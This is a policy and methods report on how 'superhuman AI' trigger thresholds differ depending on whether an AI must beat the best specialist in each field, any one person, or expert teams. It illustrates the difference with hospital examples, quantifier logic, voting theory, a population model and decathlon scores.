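# Superhuman AI thresholds: better than the best specialist in each field, or better than any one person overall?

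## What it means to say that an AI outperforms humans

A superhuman AI threshold is a level of ability above which an AI system counts as better than people. Proposals to ban superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability in nearly all intellectual work), or to stop AI development somewhere short of it, need such a threshold, and often use wording like "outperforms humans in most domains". That wording doesn't specify which humans the AI must outperform. It could mean the best specialist in each field, or any one person across all fields taken together. The second threshold is much easier to reach, because nobody is good at everything.

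Take a hospital with four departments, each with one doctor who is the best in that specialty. Two AI systems sit the same examinations as the doctors. System A scores higher than the cardiologist in cardiology, higher than the neurologist in neurology, and so on through the building. System B loses to every one of these doctors in their own specialty. But the cardiologist remembers little neurology, and the paediatrician little oncology, while System B is decent at all four subjects. Its average is higher than that of any doctor on the staff. With invented scores:

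| | Cardiology | Neurology | Oncology | Paediatrics | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best cardiologist | 90 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 52.5 |
| Best neurologist | 40 | 90 | 40 | 40 | 52.5 |
| Best oncologist | 40 | 40 | 90 | 40 | 52.5 |
| Best paediatrician | 40 | 40 | 40 | 90 | 52.5 |
| System A | 95 | 95 | 95 | 95 | 95 |
| System B | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 |

A journalist could accurately write "AI outperforms doctors" about either system, but a hospital director would treat them very differently. System A could in principle take the hardest case in any department. A patient with a rare heart condition should see the cardiologist rather than System B, though System B might be a great help on a night shift with only one doctor in the building. Anthony Aguirre also uses a hospital example in *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, a chapter of his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, where the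 imagined AI, like System A, matches or exceeds the top specialists in each area.

Real claims that AI outperforms doctors can use yet another comparison group. In October 2026, Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced a diagnostic system that did much better than doctors on difficult simulated cases. Those doctors were general physicians, according to Revell's *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* (2026). Specialists or teams normally handle such cases, but neither took part, as Сизов's Ukrainian news report *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках* (2026) pointed out. The study is therefore good evidence that the system beats a generalist working alone, but it cannot settle whether the system resembles System A.

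### What a trigger does

This ambiguity causes more trouble in a law than in a newspaper, because a law may use the description as a trigger. A trigger is a condition in a law or agreement that starts a halt, a ban or another duty as soon as an AI system meets it.

Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes commitments under which a developer whose model has capability X must have protections Y in place, and must delay release or further development until they are ready. In its worked example, a developer whose model could talk a novice through building a chemical or biological weapon may not release the model, or even store it, without reliable protection against misuse and theft. In practice, this probably means pausing development when warning signs appear. The safest version leaves a buffer by starting the duty when tests suggest the capability is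 close.

A trigger can lead to a review, in which the developer has to show that its safeguards are good enough before it goes further, or to a full stop. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed something like such a review in November 2026 in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes "relative to people". They did not say where the first limit should be or who would check it, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). Some companies have promised a full stop in their safety policies, with varying firmness. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) credits OpenAI with a commitment to halt further development at critical capability levels, but finds that most of the twelve developers it covers had made no clear, binding promise to halt.

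Many triggers don't require comparing an AI's performance with a human's. *The Closing Window* (2026) considers a regime that restricts AI training above a set amount of computing power, which an inspector can check by tracking chips and data centres. In the weapons example, the ideal experiment compares novices who have the AI with novices who lack it. Only the condition "better than humans" requires someone to decide which humans the AI must beat.

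That decision is easy to overlook because capability thresholds tend to be loose in other ways too. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes the definitions in company frameworks and international appeals as largely qualitative. Researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) disagreed about whether "red lines", thresholds that trigger a large response, are a good idea. Even supporters recognized that abstract red lines are hard to measure. One participant worried that more concrete lines are less closely tied to the underlying danger, and another warned that a line set too early could hold back useful work.

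Suppose a law halts the development of medical AI once a system "outperforms doctors". The wording doesn't specify whether the halt starts with System B or only with System A. If it starts only with System A, all the research that leads from B to A is legal, and the halt could come years later.

### Choosing the opponent

The *comparison class* is the set of people or groups against whom evaluators measure an AI. It could be ordinary adults, typical qualified specialists, the best specialist alive or an entire research institute. None of these is a neutral default. Keep the Future Human notes that people differ so much in their ability at any given kind of cognitive work that there is no single "human level" to reach.

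In the *best-specialist test*, evaluators compare the AI with the best human in each domain, such as the best cardiologist in cardiology and the best oncologist in oncology. The best human scores in every domain make up the *human frontier*, which is the row of four 90s in the table. No single doctor has all four of those scores, so an AI that beats the best specialist in every domain has exceeded a standard that only a large group of experts meets collectively.

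Measuring the human frontier is harder than defining it. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) divide cognition into ten faculties, such as memory, reasoning and social cognition, and propose giving the same tasks to an AI and to a large sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. An AI that scored at or above the sample's maximum in every faculty would have reached that sample's frontier. But Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that the uncertainty around a maximum is difficult to estimate. Any practical sample will also probably miss people at the extremes of human ability, such as the world's best neurologist, so its frontier will tend to be lower than the real one.

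In the *single-person test*, evaluators compare the AI with the same person across all domains, then repeat this for each person, and the AI must beat every one. They can count the domains the AI wins or compare overall scores. System B passes either way. It beats the cardiologist in three of four departments and by 75 to 52.5 on average, and the same holds against the other three doctors.

Some comparisons with an individual are less demanding. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) sets the bar for artificial general intelligence at one well-educated adult and explicitly excludes a "superhuman aggregate" of what all educated people know. An AI could match that adult but still fail the single-person test because a polymath outperforms it.

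In the *group test*, an AI competes against a large, organised group of experts working together. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) reserves the word superintelligence for a system that passes this test on virtually all tasks. Its example is a group of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. The paper also allows the group to hand the problem to its strongest member, so an AI that passes the test in a domain has also beaten the best specialist there. However, an AI can beat every specialist individually and still fail the group test. For example, a system that outperforms each doctor separately might miss something that the whole staff would catch by discussing the patient together.

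All of this depends on what counts as a *domain*, meaning a field of cognitive work in which evaluators make a separate comparison. The table treats each department as a domain, and System B fails the best-specialist test in all four. If evaluators instead treat medicine as a single domain and average the same four department scores, the best human score is 52.5 and System B passes the test with 75.

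Dividing human ability into more fields leaves more room for specialists, so the two tests can differ more. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) notes that theories of cognition usually list ten to twenty broad abilities, while a US occupational database lists 232 work activities and a European one about 14,000 skills. A gifted person might do fairly well across ten broad abilities, but nobody has practised more than a small fraction of 14,000 skills.

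### Why uneven abilities make the choice urgent

System A and System B are unrealistic in that each has the same score in every domain. Real AI systems have a *jagged profile*, meaning they are far above human level in some domains and below it in others. In *The Shape of AI*, on One Useful Thing, Ethan Mollick recalls that he and his co-authors coined the phrase "jagged frontier" for this in 2023, and he contrasts AI's strength in medical diagnosis with its weakness at fairly simple visual puzzles. In February 2026, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) still described leading systems as able to answer expert-level science questions but prone to trouble counting the objects in a picture.

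People are uneven too, of course. For this reason Morris and colleagues measure an AI's unevenness against an average over many people. For each task *i* they take the AI's score *x*, subtract the human average *μ*, and divide by the human standard deviation *σ*, which measures how widely people's scores spread:

*z*ᵢ = (*x*ᵢ − *μ*ᵢ) / *σ*ᵢ

The result measures how far above or below the average person the AI is, in a unit that is the same for every task. It is then capped, for instance at 3 in either direction, so that one enormous strength does not outweigh the rest. The jaggedness index is the standard deviation of these capped values across tasks. An index of zero means the AI is equally far above the average person at every task, or equally far below.

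The index caps scores at three standard deviations above the human average, a level that about one person in 740 reaches if human scores follow a bell curve. An AI that only just reaches that level gets the same score as one that beats the best specialist in the world. The index is useful for comparing the shapes of two models' abilities, but it cannot show whether either model has passed the best-specialist test, so it cannot be used for a trigger based on that test.

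To see how unevenness affects the tests, suppose two AI systems are improving in the hospital, on a scale with no upper limit. A smooth system starts at 50 in every department and gains one point a month in each. In month 3 its average is 53, above every doctor's 52.5, so it passes the single-person test on overall score. In month 41 it reaches 91 in every department and beats all four specialists at once. It passes the two tests 38 months apart entirely because the doctors specialise.

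A jagged system starts with the same average but scores 80 in cardiology, 60 in neurology, 40 in oncology and 20 in paediatrics. It too gains a point a month in each field. Its average also passes the doctors' in month 3, but it beats the best cardiologist in month 11 and the best paediatrician only in month 71. This system meets the two tests 68 months apart, and in that time people who read the same sentence in the same law could reasonably disagree about whether the halt should have begun.

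Unevenness does not always widen the gap, because when a system passes a threshold depends on how its scores are spread across subjects as well as on their average. If wins in three departments out of four are enough, a system that starts with 65 in three subjects and 5 in the last will beat three specialists in month 26, well before the smooth system beats any, even though it will still be very poor at paediatrics.

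Helen Toner, a policy researcher, doubts that AI's abilities will soon become even enough for much of this problem to go away. In her October 2025 talk *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, she gives several reasons. Developers can train a model intensively on tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as mathematics and code, but much less easily on business strategy, where it may take years to learn whether a decision was right. Some jobs come with all their context in text files, while others depend on knowing which colleague to phone. In some settings, adversaries try to make the AI fail. None of this implies slow progress, and Toner accepts that AI may eventually surpass people at most or all things, but she argues that the order in which abilities arrive, and the time between them, will matter a great deal on the way. Others expect the weaknesses to disappear once AI can automate AI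 research and repair them itself. Morris and colleagues, who think jaggedness will probably last, concede that a sufficiently advanced system might do this. Even then, the jagged period would come first, and a trigger has to work during it.

### Simplifications

This report considers only cognitive domains. It excludes plumbing, football, and the parts of surgery that depend on steady hands. Hendrycks and colleagues draw the same line because they want to measure the mind and leave out the quality of its "actuators or sensors". The line can be blurry, however. Toner gives the example of an experienced laboratory scientist who can advise a colleague over a video call. The advice is cognitive work by the usual definition, but it rests on decades of handling equipment.

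Domains also count equally, so a win in medieval history counts as much as a win in virology. Hendrycks and colleagues also weight their ten abilities equally, to reward breadth. Someone worried about engineered pandemics would weight the domains differently. But any other set of weights would also have to be justified, and the difference between the tests does not depend on which weights are used.

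Here, an AI's cost and speed do not affect whether it outperforms humans. An AI that needs a month and a million dollars to reach a better diagnosis than a cardiologist reaches in an afternoon still counts as the better cardiologist. Researchers disagree on how to treat speed. Hendrycks and colleagues count it as one of the ten abilities they assess, Burnell and colleagues measure it separately because it depends partly on hardware and networks, and Genewein and colleagues expect a superintelligence to work perhaps ten times faster than the experts it beats.

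## How the word "most" separates the two tests

If a trigger required an AI to win in every domain, evaluators would get the same answer whether they compared it with the best specialist in each field or counted its wins against one person at a time. The tests can give different answers when the wording allows exceptions, as "most" and "essentially all" do, because the AI may then lose to different people in different domains.

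### The tests in symbols

There are *D* domains and *N* people. Person *i* scores *h*(*i*, *d*) in domain *d*, and the AI scores *a*(*d*). The *quota*, *q*, is the share of domains the AI must win. For "most", the quota is more than half, so with 20 domains the AI needs at least 11 wins. "Essentially all" has no agreed quota, but 95%, or 19 wins out of 20, is a reasonable guess.

An AI passes the best-specialist test if

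*a*(*d*) ≥ maxᵢ *h*(*i*, *d*) in at least *qD* domains,

where maxᵢ picks out the highest human score in that domain.

The single-person test has two forms. An AI passes the *domain-count form* if

for every person *i*: *a*(*d*) ≥ *h*(*i*, *d*) in at least *qD* domains.

The *total-score form* has no quota. An AI passes it if

for every person *i*: (1/*D*) Σ *a*(*d*) ≥ (1/*D*) Σ *h*(*i*, *d*),

where both sums run over all the domains. In all three tests a draw counts as a win. A stricter reading of "outperforms" would replace ≥ with >, and the arguments below would still work.

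The tests differ in how much checking they need. The best-specialist test takes *D* comparisons, one for each score on the human frontier. The total-score form takes only one, against the *all-rounder*, the person with the highest average, because an AI that beats that average beats everyone's. The domain-count form has no such shortcut, because an AI could win 15 of 20 domains against the all-rounder and still lose 11 to someone with a lower average who is strong where the AI is weak.

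### Swapping "every person" and "most domains"

A grid can represent both tests, with a row for each person, a column for each domain, and a cell recording whether the AI beat that person in that domain. With a quota of 100%, the best-specialist test requires the AI to beat every person in each column, and the domain-count form requires it to win every domain in each row. Both require the AI to win every cell, so at that quota they are the same test.

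With a lower quota, it matters whether evaluators count by column (domain) or by row (person). In the best-specialist test, a column counts only if the AI wins all of it, so the AI must beat everyone in the same list of domains. In the domain-count form, the list can differ from person to person. An AI may therefore win 19 domains against each person without having 19 domains in which it beats everyone. Campaign wording such as "all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks" can be read either way.

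The semanticists Altman and Winter discuss this ambiguity in *Computing Scope Dominance with Upward Monotone Quantifiers*, using the sentence "At least half of the students saw every teacher". It can mean that the same group, at least half of the students, saw all the teachers, or that at least half of the students saw each teacher, possibly a different group for each one. The first reading implies the second. If we replace students with domains and teachers with people, the first reading is the best-specialist test and the second is the domain-count form.

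Altman and Winter also report a 1986 result by Westerståhl on when such an inference is reliable. It covers finite groups and phrases like "most" or "every", for which extra wins can never make a true claim false. Apart from trivial cases, swapping the order of two such phrases is safe only if the original first phrase means "some" or the original second phrase means "every". Going from "in most domains, against every person" to "against every person, in most domains" is safe because "every person" is originally second. The reverse is safe only if there is just one person, or if the quota is so high that "most" means "all".

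The proof gives a method for constructing counterexamples, and two people are enough. Suppose the AI beats Ann only in domains 1 to 11 of 20, and beats Ben only in domains 10 to 20. It beats each of them in 11 domains, which is most of the 20, but it beats both only in domains 10 and 11. It therefore wins just 2 of the 20 domains on the best-specialist test.

The case of a single person matters because people often draw "human level" as one profile. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) has a diagram of 20 domains in which a circle stands for "a human" and a hypothetical superintelligence is ahead in all but three. Both counting tests give 17 out of 20, so a reader can't tell which one the diagram represents. In *Scope Dominance with Upward Monotone Quantifiers*, Altman, Peterzil and Winter prove more generally that the order of the two phrases makes no difference when one of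 them names a single individual.

### Twenty specialists and a runner-up

Suppose there are 20 fields, each with its own specialist. Each specialist scores 90 in their own field, where nobody does better, and 40 in the other 19. The AI scores 85 in every field, which makes it second-best in all of them.

| Test | AI's result | "Most" | "Essentially all" (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-specialist | Wins 0 of 20 domains | Fails | Fails |
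| Single-person, domain-count form | Wins 19 of 20 against each person | Passes | Passes |
| Single-person, total-score form | 1,700 points against 850 for each person | Passes | Passes |

(The total-score form has no quota, so its result is the same in both columns.)

Nineteen wins against each person and none against the best specialists is the largest gap possible with 20 people and a 95% quota. If the AI passes the domain-count form, each person beats it in at most (1 − *q*)*D* domains. Together, *N* people can beat it in at most *N*(1 − *q*)*D*, and they reach that number only when no two of them beat it in the same place. So the AI must still beat everyone in at least

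*D* − *N*(1 − *q*)*D* domains.

If the AI must beat each person in 95% of domains, a group of 20 people could still leave it with no domain in which it beats all of them. The smallest group that could do this has 1/(1 − *q*) people, rounded up, where *q* is the share of domains the AI must win against each person. That is three people if the AI must win 11 domains out of 20, and 100 people if it must win 99%.

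To guarantee that an AI which passes the domain-count form also beats the best specialists in most domains, a law would have to set the quota above 1 − 1/(2*N*), where *N* is the number of people. With eight billion people and any list of domains that someone could write down, the AI would have to win every domain. The actual gap depends on how specialised people are, and they may overlap much more than these 20 specialists do, but the quota alone can't remove it.

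Voting theory has long studied the same problem. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) treats each task as a voter that ranks the competing AI systems. Setting draws aside, an AI that passes the domain-count form for "most" is a *Condorcet winner*, a candidate who beats every rival in a one-on-one vote. An AI that passes the best-specialist test for "most" has more than half of the first-place votes, which is much harder. In the paper's example of a five-event contest, one competitor beats both of the others head to head but only ties for the most first places. Many contests have no Condorcet winner, so if an AI fails the domain-count form, it doesn't follow that some person would have passed it.

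The encyclopedia entry *Voting Methods* notes that "supported by more than 50 percent of the voters" becomes ambiguous when there are more than two candidates. Its example has 21 voters and four candidates. Suppose the voters are domains, one candidate is an AI and the other three are people. The AI beats the first person in 13 domains, the second in 11 and the third in 14, so it outperforms each of them in most domains. Yet it comes first in only six of the 21. If evaluators award three points for first place in a domain, two for second and one for third, the AI loses to the second person by 38 points to 44. Of two eighteenth-century voting theorists, the Marquis de Condorcet would have declared the AI the winner, and Jean-Charles de Borda would have chosen the second person.

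### Winning most domains and losing on total score

So far the best-specialist test has been harder to pass than the test against any one person. It is harder in general than the domain-count form of that test, but if it only requires beating the best specialists in "most" fields, an AI can pass it and still fail the total-score form.

Suppose an AI is tested in 20 domains. It scores 100 in 11 of them, where the best specialist scores 95, and zero in the other nine. The AI beats the best specialist in most domains, but its total score is 1,100. A person who scores 60 in every domain has a higher total of 1,200.

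The AI fails because it is so extremely weak in nine domains. With 12 points in each of them, it would total 1,208 and pass. An AI with a moderately jagged profile is therefore unlikely to end up in this position, but one that cannot do certain kinds of work at all might.

Averaging scores takes into account the margin of each win, which counting wins ignores. *Vote'n'Rank* (2022) explains that averages depend on the absolute differences between scores and ignore the order of the competitors, so a system can lead a ranking because of a few outlying tasks. If the AI scores 100 in nine domains and 50 in the other 11, its total is 1,450 points, compared with the all-rounder's 1,200. But the all-rounder is better in 11 of the 20 domains, so this AI passes the total-score form and fails the domain-count form for "most".

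Averages also require a common scale. The two counting tests require only knowing whether the AI did better than a person in each domain, such as chess or contract law, whereas the total-score form requires a way to compare ten points of chess with ten points of law. In the earlier example, the AI scored 100 in 11 domains and zero in nine. If the examiners had marked those 11 domains out of 200 instead, the AI would have 2,200 points and the all-rounder 1,860, so the AI would now win although nobody's ability had changed.

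Some theories of intelligence are based on an average. Genewein and colleagues draw on the Legg–Hutter score, which defines an agent's intelligence as its average performance over all computable tasks, with more weight on simpler ones. This average can rise even if the agent remains very bad at some tasks. In *Human ≠ AGI*, Yampolskiy (2020) used the same kind of average to reach a conclusion he called somewhat controversial: an agent combining the abilities of all the AI systems of 2020 would on average outperform any person across all possible problem domains, though perhaps not humanity as a whole. One person can learn only a small share of all domains, and people cannot easily combine their skills in one mind. The argument is based on definitions and relies on counting all possible problems, including many that nobody cares about. Anyone who accepts it, though, would have to say that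 AI passed the total-score form years ago.

### Which tests imply which

Two implications always hold, and both have short proofs.

An AI that passes the best-specialist test also passes the domain-count form with the same quota. It matches or beats the best human in at least *qD* domains. No one scores higher than the best human in any of those domains, so the AI also matches or beats each person in all of them.

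An AI that passes either counting test with a quota of 100% also passes the total-score form. It scores at least as high as any person in every domain, so its total and average scores are also at least as high.

The examples above rule out everything else:

| An AI that passes this test… | Best-specialist, same quota | Domain-count, same quota | Total-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-specialist, quota below 100% | – | Always passes | May fail |
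| Domain-count, quota below 100% | May fail | – | May fail |
| Total-score | May fail | May fail | – |
| Either counting test, quota 100% | Always passes | Always passes | Always passes |

The total-score form is therefore not generally harder or easier than the other two. The runner-up AI passes it easily, but the AI with nine zeros fails it while passing the other two.

A common benchmark statistic resembles the domain-count form but is weaker. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) defines the *mean win rate* as the share of competitors that a system matches or beats on each task, averaged over all tasks. It is popular partly because it doesn't need a common scale. With people as the competitors, the runner-up AI has a mean win rate of 95%. An AI that beats 99 people in everything but loses to one polymath in everything has a mean win rate of 99%, yet it fails all three tests. Averaging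 over people can hide a single person who is better, which the wording "every person" prevents. A trigger based on the mean win rate would therefore be easier to meet than either counting test.

### A published formula

*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (Chojecki, 2025) expresses a comparison of this kind as a formula. The scale runs from fixed automation to superintelligence, and the first of six conditions for the top level is outperforming teams of human experts, which Chojecki calls expert ensembles.

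The formula sorts tasks into families, which play the part of domains. Write *A*(*F*) for the AI's average quality on the tasks in family *F* and *H*(*F*) for that of the experts. The AI's margin is

*m*(*F*) = (*A*(*F*) − *H*(*F*)) / *σ*(*F*),

where *σ*(*F*) is the standard deviation of the task-by-task differences between AI and experts, divided by the square root of the number of tasks. The AI wins the family if *m*(*F*) reaches a threshold fixed in advance, for instance 2. The *coverage*, Γ, is the share of families it wins.

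Suppose quality runs from 0 to 1, the AI is ahead by 0.04 on average, and the differences have a standard deviation of 0.10. With 25 tasks in the family, *σ* is 0.02 and the margin is exactly 2, so the AI wins. With nine tasks, *σ* is about 0.033 and the margin is 1.2, so the AI doesn't win. It is equally good in both cases, but nine tasks provide too little evidence. Requiring enough evidence is a sensible precaution against lucky results, but an evaluator who writes short tests will delay the trigger.

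Chojecki's paper defines superintelligence as coverage of at least 95% and a sufficient margin in every family. Chojecki acknowledges that the margin requirement forces coverage to be 100% and keeps the 95% "as a reminder". However, a later proof in the paper treats 95% of the families as enough. With 20 families, the definition requires 20 wins, while the proof requires 19.

Either way, this is a group test with the same structure as the best-specialist test. There is one list of families in which the AI wins, and under the looser version the exempt family is the same for everybody. The runner-up AI would have a coverage of zero, provided a team of experts does at least as well as its best member. But the formula doesn't guarantee this reading, because *H*(*F*) is just one human score per family. If an evaluator filled in the all-rounder's scores, the same formula would count the domains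 won against one person. Chojecki also allows the best existing automated systems to stand in for the experts, in which case the result might not be a comparison with humans.

### Splitting and merging domains

Both counting tests depend on how evaluators divide up the domains, so the result can change even if the abilities of the AI and the person don't. Suppose an AI wins 11 of 20 domains against a particular person. If the evaluators split one of the nine lost domains into three subfields, and the AI loses all three, it wins 11 of 22, which is exactly half and no longer most. If they instead split one of the domains it won into three, and it wins all three, it wins 13 of 22.

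Merging fields can have a larger effect, as it did with the four hospital departments. If evaluators combine the 20 specialists' fields into ten pairs and average the two scores in each, a specialist gets 65 in the pair that contains their own field and the AI gets 85. On the best-specialist test, the AI goes from winning none of the 20 fields to winning all ten pairs. If there are instead 100 narrow fields and 100 specialists of the same kind, the AI beats each specialist in 99% of the fields but still loses to the best specialist in every field.

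A developer who wanted to avoid a trigger, or a campaigner who wanted to set one off, would have reason to try to influence the list. Benchmark designers have worked on a version of this problem. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) proposed Nash averaging, which adjusts automatically for redundant tasks, so that adding more of the same doesn't bias the result. Lanctot and colleagues object that it can judge systems on only a few of the tasks. They also argue that if a method ignores copies of a task, evaluators have no way to give an important task more weight.

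Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2025) propose a milder approach in *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces*, where similar tasks share some of their weight and a new near-copy hardly affects tasks that are unlike it. If the three subfields in the example above shared the weight of the original domain, the AI would still have 11 out of 20. But sharing weight would not help with the ten merged pairs, because averaging changes who wins each of those comparisons. The designer also has to supply a measure of how similar any two tasks are. For a law, this would mean deciding whether cardiology and neurology are two domains or two parts of one before counting how many domains an AI had won.

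## How specialised people are, and how far apart that puts the two bars

Real people don't fit as neat a pattern as the 20 specialists in the earlier example. Someone who is good at one kind of mental work is usually fairly good at others, which narrows the gap between the all-rounder (the person with the highest average) and the human frontier. But reaching the top of a field takes years, so a person can do it in only a few fields in a working life, which widens the gap.

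### Abilities that go together

Psychologists have known for over a century that people who do well in one subject tend to do well in others. In 1904 Charles Spearman compared schoolchildren's results in six subjects and found that every pair correlated positively. A correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores rise and fall exactly together, and 0 means that one score doesn't help in guessing the other. The correlations ranged from 0.40, between music and telling musical pitches apart, to 0.83, between classics and French. Later test batteries show the same pattern. A single statistical factor, which Spearman called general intelligence, typically accounts for 40 to 50% of the differences between people's results.

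Most of these tests need little special training, though. A bright person can do well on an unfamiliar puzzle in an afternoon, but needs a great deal of training to read a heart scan. Professional skills therefore probably correlate less strongly with each other than test scores do, especially near the top, where nearly everyone is bright and people differ mainly in how they have spent their time.

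Researchers who change direction lose some of the advantage they have built up. In *The Pivot Penalty in Research*, Hill, Yin and colleagues (2025) measured how far scientists and inventors moved from their own earlier work, and found that the impact of the new work fell steeply with distance. The study used 25.8 million papers and 1.7 million US patents, according to Nature Asia. Scientists who made large moves were less likely to write a paper in the top 5% by citations. Many researchers switched to studying COVID-19 during the pandemic, and their papers generally had a high impact because demand for information was so high, but those who had come from further away still did markedly worse. The penalty is not purely a measure of skill, because citations also depend on reputation, which may not carry over to a new field.

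### The burden of knowledge

In *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2009), the economist Benjamin Jones argues that the time problem gets worse with every generation because inventors must learn what is already known before they can add to it. As knowledge accumulates, they can study for longer or master a narrower slice. If they choose the narrower slice, they need colleagues who know the rest.

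US patent records fit this account. The age at which inventors obtained their first patent rose by about 0.6 years per decade. The average team grew by roughly a third between 1975 and the end of the 1990s, and inventors' likelihood of moving between fields fell by about 6% per decade. Jones also found that inventors in fields with more to learn were more specialised and worked in larger teams, but did not start noticeably later, so they seem to have coped by narrowing their expertise.

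*Age and Great Invention* (Jones, 2010) also found that Nobel Prize winners and great inventors began producing major ideas about eight years later at the end of the twentieth century than at its beginning. They did not make up for the delay by being more productive after early middle age. Even exceptional people therefore have fewer productive years, and fewer chances to reach the top of a second field.

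Trends like these could have other causes, such as changes in university hiring or grant funding. Clancy, who writes the newsletter *What's New Under the Sun*, describes a better test by Agrawal, Goldfarb and Teodoridis. The collapse of the Soviet Union suddenly gave Western researchers access to a large stock of Soviet knowledge, and Soviet mathematicians had been much stronger in some subfields than in others. If Jones is right, the subfields that received the most new knowledge should have needed larger teams afterwards, and teams did grow more in those subfields.

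In *The Death of Renaissance Scientist*, Risha, Lin and colleagues (2023) looked for the change in individual careers. They sorted the papers of 2.3 million scientists into 292 fields and counted a scientist as a generalist if no field held half or more of their papers. The share of generalists fell from about 55% in the 1960s to 40% in the 2010s. This definition is generous, since the average scientist published in only four of the 292 fields.

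More recent data are less clear. In *Has Scientific Talent Shifted from Depth to Breadth?*, Nee, Zhong and Ni (2026) sampled about 48,000 papers from six fields and reconstructed the earlier publications of 1,754 authors. Between 2010 and 2022, teams grew by 37% and papers covered slightly narrower topics, as Jones's account predicts, but individual authors did not become measurably narrower. Their breadth rose by 0.019 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a margin of error that includes no change. It rose by a little more in 2023–2025, after generative AI had spread, but that increase shrinks when Nee and colleagues compare the same number of papers per author, so some of it may only reflect people publishing more.

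There are also doubts about the theory itself. According to UCLA Anderson Review, Esposito argues that economic models may overstate how much each generation has to learn, because knowledge goes out of date and new inventors need not learn what nobody uses any more. But even the critical essay *against the burden of knowledge* accepts that the theory is a simple explanation for older authors, larger teams and fewer people contributing to several fields.

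If Jones is right, any one person falls further behind the human frontier as knowledge grows, and the gap between the two bars widens. The share of generalists took half a century to fall by 15 percentage points, which is slow by the standards of AI. A law written to last ten years would therefore need to account for the size of the existing gap but not for its growth.

### A model with eight billion people

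A simple model can illustrate that size, though nobody has measured its inputs across real professions. It has eight billion people and 20 domains, and skill in each domain follows a bell curve. Scores are in standard deviations above the human average, and every pair of domains has the same correlation, *r*.

The best person in any one domain then stands about 6.3 standard deviations above the average, because that is the level only one person in eight billion would exceed. An average over many domains varies much less from person to person, since most people's strengths and weaknesses partly cancel. With *D* domains, its standard deviation is

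√((1 + (*D* − 1)*r*) / *D*).

For 20 domains and a correlation of 0.3, the standard deviation of people's average scores is 0.58 times that of a single domain. The best average in the world is again 6.3 of these smaller standard deviations above the mean, or about 3.7 single-domain standard deviations.

A smooth AI that scored exactly this best average in every field would match the all-rounder's total, so it would just pass the total-score form of the single-person test. The last column below shows how many people would still beat it in any given field.

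| Correlation between fields | Best person in one field | Best average over 20 fields | People who beat the AI in each field |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.3 | 1.4 | About 630 million |
| 0.3 | 6.3 | 3.7 | About 1 million |
| 0.6 | 6.3 | 5.0 | About 2,500 |

If ability in one field had no correlation with ability in another, the best all-round person would be rather ordinary in each field, and an AI could match that person while one person in 13 outperformed it in each field. With a correlation of 0.6, the two bars are much closer, but a couple of thousand people in every field still outperform the AI. The middle row uses a correlation a little below those in most of Spearman's subjects and later test batteries, to allow for the effect of training.

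Even the all-rounder would beat this AI in about ten of the 20 domains. The all-rounder's scores average 3.7, but in a typical case with a correlation of 0.3, they would range from about 2.1 in the weakest subject to 5.2 in the strongest, where about 700 people would still be better. Roughly half would be above 3.7, so the AI might well fail the domain-count form for "most".

A slightly better AI would pass it. Keeping the correlation at 0.3, these are the levels that a smooth AI would have to reach in every field:

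| Test | Level needed |
|---|---|
| Single-person, total-score form | 3.7 |
| Single-person, domain-count form, 11 of 20 domains | 3.8 |
| Single-person, domain-count form, 19 of 20 domains | 5.5 |
| Best-specialist, either quota | 6.3 or a little more |

If the wording is "most", the two forms of the single-person test set nearly the same bar, far below the level of the best specialists. If it is "essentially all", the domain-count form raises the bar most of the way to that level. Among eight billion people, there will always be a few who are superb at two things, and any one of them can stop the AI from winning 19 domains out of 20 by beating it at both.

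If skills are correlated, adding more domains lowers the best average only slightly. With a correlation of 0.3, increasing the number of domains to 100 lowers it from 3.7 to 3.5. With no correlation, it falls from 1.4 to 0.6.

The model probably underestimates the gap. An average of 3.7 standard deviations means being better than all but one person in 8,000, and in the model, someone can reach roughly that level in 20 professions at once, although nobody has time to train for them all. Bell curves are also a poor guide to the extreme top of a profession that most people never enter. A lifetime of practice could put the best cardiologist much more than 6.3 standard deviations ahead of the general public.

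### The decathlon

Athletics has an agreed scoring system that covers both specialists and all-rounders, which cognitive work lacks. The comparison otherwise excludes physical skills, but the decathlon is a useful check because its results are real. Its scoring tables convert a time, height or distance in each of ten events into points, and can also score the world records of specialists who enter only one event.

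| Event | Points for the world record | Points in the best decathlon |
|---|---|---|
| 100 metres | 1,202 | 963 |
| Long jump | 1,312 | 1,010 |
| Shot put | 1,323 | 851 |
| High jump | 1,244 | 850 |
| 400 metres | 1,164 | 889 |
| 110 metres hurdles | 1,142 | 1,007 |
| Discus | 1,416 | 882 |
| Pole vault | 1,335 | 1,051 |
| Javelin | 1,331 | 918 |
| 1,500 metres | 1,218 | 705 |
| **Total** | **12,687** | **9,126** |

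The right-hand column gives results for Kevin Mayer of France, who set the men's decathlon world record in 2018. Nobody has come close to that record lately. The highest decathlon score in World Athletics' summary of this year's season, *Ehammer and Kälin complete historic Swiss double* (2026), is Simon Ehammer's 8,778. The ten specialists' records add up to 12,687 points, so Mayer's record score is 72% of their combined total.

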